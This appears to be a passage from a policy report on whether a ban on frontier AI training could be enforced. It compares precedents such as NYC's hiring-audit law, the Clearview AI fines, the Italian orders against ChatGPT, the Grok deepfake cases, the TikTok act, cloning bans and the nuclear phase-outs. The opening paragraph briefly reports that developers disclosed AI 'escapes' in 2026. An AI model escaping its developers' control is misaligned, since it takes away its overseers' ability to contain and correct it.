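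The sceptics describe the existing prohibitions accurately, but this does not prove that a stronger one is impossible. The Commission has never proposed a ban on frontier training, so governments have never had to vote on one. Circumstances have also changed since negotiators settled the rules for models in 2023, when no developer had disclosed an escape like those of 2026. The record does show that a ban would be a new kind of law for the EU and could not simply extend the existing list of prohibitions.

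The Commission must review the prohibitions regularly, which gives supporters an opportunity to propose an addition. To ban development, legislators would have to extend Article 5, which now covers only the sale and use of AI systems, to include models and training. They would also need to lift the research exemptions in Article 2 for the largest training runs and give the AI Office power to stop a run in progress. If they only added superintelligence to the present list, a company could still legally build it in Paris and use it in California.

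## Compliance with other AI rules: audits, orders and fines

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over frontier developers only since August 2026, so older and narrower rules give better evidence of whether AI companies obey the law. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023. European privacy regulators have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI and ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. In 2026 authorities in several countries tried to stop the chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people. Companies mostly complied when they had customers or assets to lose and could satisfy the authorities without giving up their business.

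### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

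In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 13 notices to applicants and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a public tracker listed audits from 25 companies by September 2024.

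The study could not establish whether this was mass disobedience. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. An employer can decide that its own use falls short of this and post nothing. Outsiders cannot see how managers use the score, so they cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were fair, or perhaps because employers with worse results posted nothing.

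The city's enforcement agency did not do much better than the students. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's work on the law "ineffective". The agency depended on complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls. Agency staff found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. Job applicants often do not know that an employer has used AI to screen them, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so they have no reason to complain.

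The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. They can add up daily, so a year of violation could cost as much as $547,500 (365 × $1,500). If an audit costs $20,000, the deterrence condition implies that an employer should pay for it when the chance of paying the full penalty exceeds 3.7% (20,000/547,500).

Suppose the city reviews one employer in ten and notices one breach in 17, as its staff did with the 32 audits. The chance of a penalty falls to 0.6% and the expected penalty to about $3,200, so the employer saves money by ignoring the law. The city could deter it by raising the fine more than sixfold. But if reviewers noticed two breaches in three, the existing fine would be enough, because the expected penalty would rise to $36,500. Detection was therefore the main weakness, assuming the city charges for every day of the breach. If it treats a year of noncompliance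 as one first offence, the employer risks only $500 and has no financial reason to buy the audit.

A ban on AI models that "greatly accelerate" AI research would give frontier developers similar room to decide that the law did not apply to them, though a compute threshold would give them much less. Inspectors would also be watching five to ten American developers instead of thousands of employers, so they could investigate each one thoroughly.

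### Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells access to a searchable database, mainly to police forces. European privacy regulators decided it had no legal basis for collecting this data. They ordered it to stop and to delete their residents' photographs, and fined it a total of about €100 million.

| Country | Year | Fine |
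|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for failing to comply |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

Clearview had apparently paid none of these fines by October 2025, when the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria. The company argues that it has no office or customers in the EU and that European law does not apply to it. Regulators had nothing in Europe to seize, and American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

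In Britain the company appealed, and a tribunal ruled in October 2023 that British data protection law did not cover its activities because it worked only for foreign governments, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, but the lower tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, as A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to the British regulator's announcement, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (ICO, 2025). Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending in March 2026, almost four years after the fine.

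Private lawsuits in Illinois achieved more. A 2008 state law lets people sue a company that takes their biometric data without consent. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving financial loss. To settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, and to stop supplying Illinois police for five years.

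A separate class action covered so many people that Clearview could not have paid the damages sought. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gives the claimants a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million. The stake gives the people whose faces Clearview copied a financial interest in its growth. More than 20 state attorneys general had objected to the settlement, partly because it did not require Clearview to change its practices.

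Location explains most of the difference between Illinois and Europe. American judges have power over an American company and its assets, whereas the European regulators had broader laws but could not enforce them against the company. A state prosecutor could have used the same American courts, but private enforcement still mattered because the claimants' lawyers expected a share of any award and did not need to wait for an official to act.

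European regulators could penalize Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. A European country could similarly punish its own companies for using a banned foreign model, although this would not stop the developer from training it.

A training ban could not rely on private lawsuits like those in Illinois, because an illegal training run would not necessarily injure anyone who could sue. The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, is a better model because it lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. An engineer who could receive a share of a billion-dollar fine would have a strong reason to report a secret training run.

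### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The order was immediate because the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets national authorities restrict processing before they finish an investigation. The Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for using personal data to train its models. It also objected to ChatGPT's inaccurate answers about people and its lack of an age check.

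OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day, even though it had no establishment in the EU at the time. It met the Garante's conditions in four weeks, adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain the model, although the training data was one of the Garante's main concerns.

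In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training on users' data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform them properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that this was the only GDPR fine over generative AI in Europe, so none remains in force.

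In reasons published in May 2026, the court held that Italy had no jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. It did not clear OpenAI of wrongdoing. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data in February 2024, during the Italian investigation. A company can therefore change its regulator by opening an office in another country, and an investigation may have to start again there. The AI Act mostly avoids this problem for frontier models because the AI Office supervises them centrally.

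Italy used the same emergency power against the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

This order achieved less than the one against OpenAI. The app was already unavailable in the app stores before the order, and Italians who had installed it could apparently still use it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with suitable hardware could run a copy that no order to DeepSeek would affect.

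### The Grok case

On 29 December 2025 xAI gave its Grok chatbot a feature for editing photographs posted on X. Users soon used it to digitally undress real people, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Several authorities responded to the same product, so their speed and powers are easier to compare than in the other cases.

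| Authority | Date | Days after launch | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 12 | Blocked Grok; Malaysia followed a day later |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | 12 January | 14 | Opened an investigation |
| California's attorney general | 16 January | 18 | Demanded by letter that xAI stop |
| European Commission | 26 January | 28 | Opened an investigation |
| Amsterdam District Court | 26 March | 87 | Banned the images, with daily penalties |
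| Minnesota | 1 August | 215 | Brought a new ban into force |
| European Union | 2 December | 338 | Brought the AI Act's new ban into force |

X started to change the product before most of these steps. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, but similar tools remained available elsewhere, including on Grok's own website (Creatives Unite, *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*). By 15 January X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes the second change to pressure from European regulators. The Asian blocks probably contributed too, and both countries lifted them within a month after X promised safeguards.

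The British and European investigations have moved much more slowly. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to have X blocked in Britain. But its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open and reports no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had also acknowledged in February that the Online Safety Act does not fully cover AI chatbots, a gap that kept it from investigating images made on the separate Grok service.

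The Commission relies on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Its investigation covers whether X should have submitted a risk report before introducing Grok's features, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle notes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The Commission could impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes, as Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains, but the case was still undecided on 3 December. By then, the Commission had fined only X and the shopping site Temu under the act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, and neither fine concerned Grok.

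Offlimits, a Dutch charity that helps victims of online abuse, got an order sooner. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, the charity decided that regulators were too slow. In February it applied to the Amsterdam court for an urgent injunction. X and xAI replied that they had added filters, but Offlimits produced screenshots showing that Grok could still make sexualised images from a photograph of a real person. The court found that the companies had not proved their safeguards worked. It ordered that Grok must not generate images undressing Dutch residents without their consent, and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still misuse it in this way (Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*).

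*Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the penalty for violating the court's order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million for each of three companies. A company that ignored the order would reach its limit after 100 days and then pay nothing more unless the court set a new penalty. That would hardly deter a company from finishing a valuable model, but it may be enough to make one improve an image filter, which costs little.

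Offlimits (2026) argues that the order effectively applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it withdrew two models for all users because it could not identify the foreign ones. A national order can have wider effects than its wording requires if a company has no practical way to obey it in only one country.

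The Dutch case is good evidence for supporters of a plain prohibition. The Commission and Ofcom have to judge whether a large company managed its risks properly, which involves thousands of documents. The Dutch judge had to decide whether Grok could still produce images that Dutch law already prohibited, and a few screenshots were enough. But a short prohibition can be enforced this quickly only if someone can show a court that it is being broken.

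American law gave xAI a better chance of resisting. The federal Take It Down Act covers the publication of such images but not the tools that make them. Minnesota banned the tools. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the law passed the state Senate unanimously and the House with one opposing vote, and that it carries civil penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. A district judge refused to suspend the law, partly because the company had waited too long, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law in one sentence, without giving reasons.

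The ban had lasted two months. The order does not settle whether the ban is constitutional, and a content-neutral limit on training compute would be easier to defend. But although the law passed by a nearly unanimous vote, it did not stay in force while the company challenged it.

### Regulators and AI training

A regulator can influence how companies train models without a fine or a formal order. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In 2024 it went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop. In November 2026, at the regulator's request, X also stopped training on data about other people that its Grok Bot agent had collected, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. On 4 December, the Commission's *DPC statement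 on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several other companies that had planned to train models on private messages had promised not to.

These promises are valuable because the regulator obtained some of them before any training began. It had a long-standing relationship with the companies and could threaten further action. But each company gave up only one source of data and could continue training on others. The regulator also has to check that the companies keep their promises, which is hard to do by examining the finished model.

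The other successful interventions concerned released products. Journalists, charities and ordinary users could see what ChatGPT and Grok did, and could test them again after the companies claimed to have fixed them. Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has never released. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run would be in a position closer to New York's, where the company held the evidence and judged whether the law applied. The known cases may also make enforcement look more successful than it is, because they exclude violations that nobody noticed.

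Compliance depended less on whether the company had a local office than on what it could lose. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it obeyed the Garante, but it wanted Italian users. Clearview had no European business to protect. Emergency powers also helped, since Italy and the Amsterdam court could act before reaching a final decision. The Commission had such powers in the Grok case but did not use them, so a statute that permits but does not require an urgent order may not produce one.

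A training ban would be much more burdensome to obey. OpenAI needed four weeks to satisfy the Garante, and xAI could keep selling Grok with better filters. Clearview could hardly delete every European face from its database without damaging its product, and it chose to fight. A frontier developer told to stop training larger models would have at least as strong a reason to resist. American authorities could seize its assets and prosecute its executives, which European regulators could not do to Clearview, but only if they discovered that it was still training.

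## Earlier technology bans: TikTok, human cloning and nuclear power

Most AI rules have left companies a way to keep their products. A ban on frontier training would make developers give up an activity, so the better precedents are short laws that ordered a company or an industry to stop. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. Britain made it a crime in 2001 to implant a cloned human embryo, and Austria and Germany outlawed nuclear power. Courts left all these laws standing, although German judges required some compensation. The laws' effects depended less on the courts than on whether the government wanted to enforce them and how much people stood to gain from the banned activity.

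### The TikTok act

Chinese law requires TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to assist the government's intelligence work. President Trump tried to ban TikTok by executive order in August 2020, but federal courts blocked him because he had exceeded his emergency powers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). ByteDance then spent two years negotiating safeguards with the Biden administration, which decided they were inadequate.

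Congress moved much faster. Members introduced a bill in early March 2024, a House committee approved it unanimously within days, and the House passed it by 352 to 65 on 13 March, according to Axios' *House passes bill that could lead to TikTok ban* (2024). The Senate hesitated, so supporters put a revised version into a package of aid for Ukraine and Israel that senators were reluctant to delay, as *TikTok 'ban' passes in the House again, moving to the Senate* explained. The House approved this version by 360 to 58. The Senate passed it by 79 to 18 on 23 April, according to Bublé's *TikTok Divestment Bill Heads To Biden's Desk* (2024). President Biden signed it the next day, about seven weeks after members introduced the original bill.

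Party leaders usually keep disputed bans out of essential bills. The TikTok ban was an exception, but it had the support of both parties' leaders, and its main target was a foreign company. A ban on frontier AI would have neither advantage.

The act has three sections and fills about five pages (note to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, 2024). It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating an app that a foreign adversary controls. It names ByteDance and TikTok, so the ban on TikTok would start automatically after 270 days unless ByteDance sold the app. For the ban to cover any other company's app, the president would first have to determine publicly that it was a significant threat.

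A company that broke the ban could owe up to $5,000 for each American user. With 170 million users, the maximum penalty was

$5,000 × 170 million = $850 billion.

Even a 1% chance of an $850 billion penalty is an expected penalty of $8.5 billion, far more than an app store could plausibly earn from one app.

The TikTok act named the companies it covered, which avoided any argument over definitions. Congress could name the leading AI developers in the same way and add a compute threshold to cover newcomers. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial, and TikTok argued that the act was one. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed because it considered the forced sale a precaution, not a punishment. A law that dissolved a named AI company would be harder to defend against that argument.

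Congress also required opponents to bring any challenge in that appeals court within 165 days, which kept the litigation short. The court upheld the act in December 2024. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the act a week later, two days before the ban began. Drafters of an AI ban could copy both requirements, which would give a developer less time to keep training while its case continued.

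The Supreme Court's reasoning in the TikTok case offers supporters of an AI ban only limited help. The justices accepted that the government had to stop a foreign adversary from collecting data on 170 million Americans, and they stressed that their ruling was narrow. An American AI developer would reply that the reasoning doesn't apply to it because no foreign government controls it.

### A valid law that the president declined to enforce

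The TikTok ban worked for less than a day. On 19 January 2025, Apple and Google suspended TikTok from their app stores, the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai cut it off, and the app went offline. No agency had written a rule or inspected anyone. This is encouraging for supporters of a self-executing ban because it suggests that a large enough penalty can make big companies obey at once.

The hosting companies restored TikTok that evening, reportedly after Trump's team assured them that they would not be liable (Rozenshtein, *The TikTok Ban Withers Away*, 2025). Trump took office the next day and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the act for 75 days. He then renewed the order four times (White House, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, 2025).

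| Order signed | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and the parties had signed binding agreements. No such agreements existed in January 2025. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* observes that the president avoided making a false certification by promising not to enforce the law.

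Apple and Google did not fully trust the promise and kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February, two days after Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. Bondi (2025) said the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against the two companies for the period of the first order.

Bondi also claimed in her letters to technology companies that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the act should be read as not limiting those powers. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the act is too clear to contain an unwritten exception. His legal argument is stronger, but it made no practical difference in 2025 because no court ordered the government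 to enforce the act.

Bondi's promise may not bind a later president. Lawfare called the companies' reliance on it "remarkably risky", with nearly a trillion dollars at stake. The government normally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a president who takes office in January 2029 would still have about a year to pursue the earliest violations. The risk of a later lawsuit might deter a cautious AI company from training a forbidden model under a friendly president. But if the ban is a criminal law, the friendly president can pardon the executives, and a later president cannot undo the pardon.

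India's ban on TikTok shows that the difficulty in the United States was political. The Indian government banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly clash on the border with China. TikTok was offline in India within days, even though the country was one of its largest markets.

### Who could have sued

Rozenshtein considered whether a rival app or a group of worried users could force the government to enforce the act. They would first need standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that states lacked standing to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, because people generally have no right to have someone else prosecuted. Even if the plaintiffs had standing, courts cannot review most decisions not to enforce a law under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Members of Congress who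 voted for the act would do no better, since individual legislators can rarely sue when a law they passed goes unenforced.

Two software engineers, Zhaocheng Tan and Garrett Reid, sued in March 2026, arguing that the president's orders and the eventual sale of TikTok cost them money because they own shares in its competitors Alphabet and Meta. A former ByteDance employee who lost his job joined them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), the government replied that shareholders cannot sue over a company's losses and that the plaintiffs had missed a 90-day deadline, counting from the September 2025 order. The plaintiffs count from January 2026, when the president approved the sale. In July the appeals court left the government's objections to the judges who will decide the whole case, and it had not ruled by mid-November.

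Congress made this problem worse by giving the attorney general sole power to enforce the act. In his September order, President Trump cited that provision to call any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the act an encroachment on his powers. A ban on frontier training could instead let state attorneys general sue violators, as the federal law on children's online privacy does. *Heckler* would not block such a suit, because the court would not have to compel a federal official to act. California's attorney general might hesitate to sue the state's largest employers, but only one state would need to be willing to sue.

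State enforcement would be a stronger safeguard than whistleblower suits modelled on the False Claims Act, because the Justice Department can ask a judge to dismiss such suits. States should also be able to collect civil penalties, in case the president pardons everyone involved.

On 22 January 2026, a day before the last order expired, ByteDance finally transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of it, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the act's limit of 20%.

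Whether the sale satisfied the act is disputed. The act prohibits any cooperation with the former owner on the algorithm that recommends videos. According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), Tan and Reid say ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the new company. President Trump determined that the deal complied because the new company would operate the algorithm and American security partners would oversee its retraining.

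In February 2025 Rozenshtein thought a sale highly unlikely, since ByteDance no longer had a reason to negotiate. The later sale suggests that even an unenforced statute can put some pressure on a company, perhaps because ByteDance could not be sure of getting another order delaying enforcement. But Congress got a weaker result than it asked for, a year late. A year's delay would matter far more for frontier AI, because selling an app late can still achieve most of the law's purpose, whereas a late ban cannot undo what a developer has learned from training a forbidden model.

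### Human cloning in Britain and the United States

Britain's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* is about as simple as a ban can be. It has two sections, and the second only gives the act's name and the territory it covers. The first makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". In most of the country, a senior prosecutor must approve any prosecution, which protects people from frivolous charges without requiring a new agency.

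Ministers had thought that a 1990 law already banned the cloning of babies in Britain, because scientists and clinics needed a licence to create or use human embryos and the regulator would never have granted one for that purpose. On 15 November 2001, however, the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos, which scientists make without fertilisation by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. According to *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, the Department of Health's notes on the new law, ministers introduced the bill on 21 November, each House of Parliament dealt with it in a single day, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling.

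The courts soon closed the gap. On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the High Court's ruling, as the health minister Yvette Cooper told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The House of Lords, then the highest court, later confirmed that the 1990 law had covered cloned embryos all along, as Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* explains. Parliament's emergency law turned out to be unnecessary, but it burdened almost no one.

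Parliament replaced the act on 1 October 2009, according to *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001 (repealed)*. The longer replacement forbids implanting any embryo outside a permitted class, and lets ministers extend that class to help families avoid certain inherited diseases. The one-sentence ban gave legislators seven years to work out these details, which is a good use for a short statute. A compute threshold could give them time to work out the details of an AI law, though it would go out of date much sooner.

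The United States failed to pass a ban on cloning babies, despite more than enough political support for one. Every member of the House opposed reproductive cloning in 2001, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning*. But members disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists hoped to use cells from cloned embryos to treat disease and did not intend to implant the embryos.

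Representative Dave Weldon's bill would have banned any human cloning, as well as shipping or importing cloned embryos and products derived from them, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302* (2001). Weldon introduced it on 16 July 2001, and the House passed it by 265 to 162 on 31 July. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that a companion bill in the Senate never came to a vote.

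In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that favours cloning, announced the birth of the first cloned baby. Few people believed it, but several members of Congress responded with bills, according to *Cloning*, a summary by the National Institutes of Health. In February 2003 the House passed Weldon's ban again, by 241 to 155. It rejected a ten-year ban on reproductive cloning alone, by 174 to 231. The Senate did not vote on either of its two rival bills, one of which also covered cloning for research.

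Weldon's supporters rejected the narrower ban because they thought it would be impossible to enforce (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Once laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, they argued, nobody could be sure that one would not end up in a womb. Sanders and Casar give much the same reason for banning the traits that could lead to superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. Opponents of Weldon's ban objected that it would hold back medical research and deny Americans treatments developed in other countries, and AI companies make the same argument.

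Britain took a narrower approach to human cloning. It let scientists create cloned embryos under licence and punished only implantation, and no one is known to have broken the law. Supporters of an AI ban could likewise first ask for the part nearly everyone accepts, which would be politically sensible. But implanting an embryo is a poor technical analogy for releasing a model, because a model may be dangerous before its developer decides to release it, whereas a cloned embryo does nothing until a doctor implants it.

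Neither the United States nor Britain has had a confirmed birth of a cloned human, although only Britain passed a national ban, so the British act cannot explain why cloning stayed rare. The low success rate of cloning is a better explanation. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. Any doctor who tried this with people would cause many miscarriages and probably some severe disabilities, and would lose the right to practise. Hardly anybody wants a cloned child enough to accept those risks, and infertile couples usually have better options.

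Several American states also banned cloning, the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over it, and Congress refused to fund research that creates or destroys embryos. These measures may have had some effect, but so few people wanted to clone humans that it would be hard to detect. The cloning laws are good evidence of how quickly a parliament can pass a ban and how a broader bill can keep a narrower one from passing, but they are almost no evidence that a ban can stop something people badly want to do.

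### Nuclear power in Austria and Germany

Austria banned nuclear power after it had finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put the plant's opening to a referendum on 5 November 1978, and voters rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and some people voted no to punish him, but he stayed in office.

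Austria's parliament passed a ban within six weeks of the referendum. Its main rule, only two sentences long, forbids building plants that generate electricity by nuclear fission and starting up any that already exist. The owners kept the Zwentendorf plant ready for several years in the hope that politicians would change their minds. An attempt in parliament to hold a second referendum failed in 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster ended the debate a year later. In 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution.

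Most estimates put the loss at Zwentendorf at about €1 billion. Public utilities owned the plant, so no private company sued for the money, and taxpayers and electricity customers bore the loss. A vote against the plant before construction began in 1972 would have cost almost nothing, but most Austrians paid little attention to nuclear power until there was a plant.

Germany's nuclear ban closed an existing industry. A 2002 law capped the electricity each reactor could still generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel's government ordered the oldest German reactors to shut for three months, and on 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all 17. The law mainly set closing dates. Eight reactors immediately lost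 their right to operate, and the last were to close by the end of 2022.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is among the most encouraging precedents for supporters of an AI ban. Within four months of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, a government that had just extended the life of the country's nuclear plants passed a law to close them. But legislators could act that quickly because Germany already had an anti-nuclear movement dating back to the 1970s, a Green party that had been in government, and an earlier phase-out law to copy.

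In Germany, a statute closing nuclear reactors held up better in court than an order to shut them down temporarily. The utility RWE challenged the order covering its Biblis plant, and the courts found it unlawful, partly because officials had not given the company a hearing. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the statute. It held that closing the reactors was not an expropriation, since the state had taken nothing for itself, and that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German reactors. That reasoning would help a government that banned frontier training after a disaster in another country.

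The court did require compensation for two kinds of loss. RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could not use all the electricity output that the 2002 law had allotted them before their reactors had to close. Some companies had also relied on the 2010 extension and invested in their plants before the policy changed in March 2011. The court did not make the state pay for the loss of the extra 12 years as such, because they came from a recent political decision and the companies had done nothing to earn them.

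Parliament's first attempt to settle the matter failed, because in 2020 the court found it inadequate. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion:

| Company | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

In return, Vattenfall dropped a separate claim for several billion euros that it had brought to an international arbitration tribunal under an investment treaty. A foreign investor in European AI might also be able to bring such a claim without going through the national courts.

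Germany owed most of this money because it had promised the companies a definite amount of output and then broken the promise. If an agency approves a series of frontier AI training runs and the legislature bans them two years later, the developer can claim that it relied on the approval. The government would owe less for a later ban if officials could withdraw the licence whenever new evidence of danger appeared.

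Compensation was also a small part of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the phase-out was costing the country about $12 billion a year. Most of that was the cost of about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, because coal plants replaced part of the lost power. A ban on frontier AI would also cause losses that no settlement with the companies would include, such as medicines that nobody discovers.

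### The investment in AI

The German nuclear industry looks small next to the AI industry. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects this year, much of it on data centres, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). If a ban made a tenth of that spending worthless, the loss would be $74 billion, about 25 times the €2.43 billion (about $2.9 billion at the time) that Germany paid.

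A ban on training would probably destroy a smaller share of the investment than a nuclear ban does, because a data centre could still serve existing models to customers, while a reactor that is not allowed to run has little value. But investors have paid for the expectation of much better models, and they would lose that even if the data centres kept operating. Neither American nor European law is likely to compensate them for this loss, so the owners of AI companies would have even more reason to fight a ban than the German utilities did.

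The investment at risk also grows each year. Austria's experience suggests that banning a technology costs least before companies build the expensive part, which is also when the public is least interested. It is too late to do that for frontier AI. A limit set above the largest training runs companies have already planned would still strand less investment than one that covered work in progress, but it would allow another generation of models, which many supporters of a ban would consider too dangerous.

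### Bans that failed, and the wider record

These cases were chosen because a short law passed or nearly passed, so their success rate doesn't show how often such bans work. Governments have reversed or delayed other bans. In 2003 Belgium passed a law to close its reactors by 2025, but its parliament repealed it in May 2025. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden decided to give up nuclear power by 2010, but it kept most of its reactors and later allowed new ones. Germany reversed its first nuclear phase-out before Fukushima, and when Russian gas supplies collapsed in 2022, it kept its last three reactors open until April 2023. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after failing to control thousands of small producers and millions of customers.

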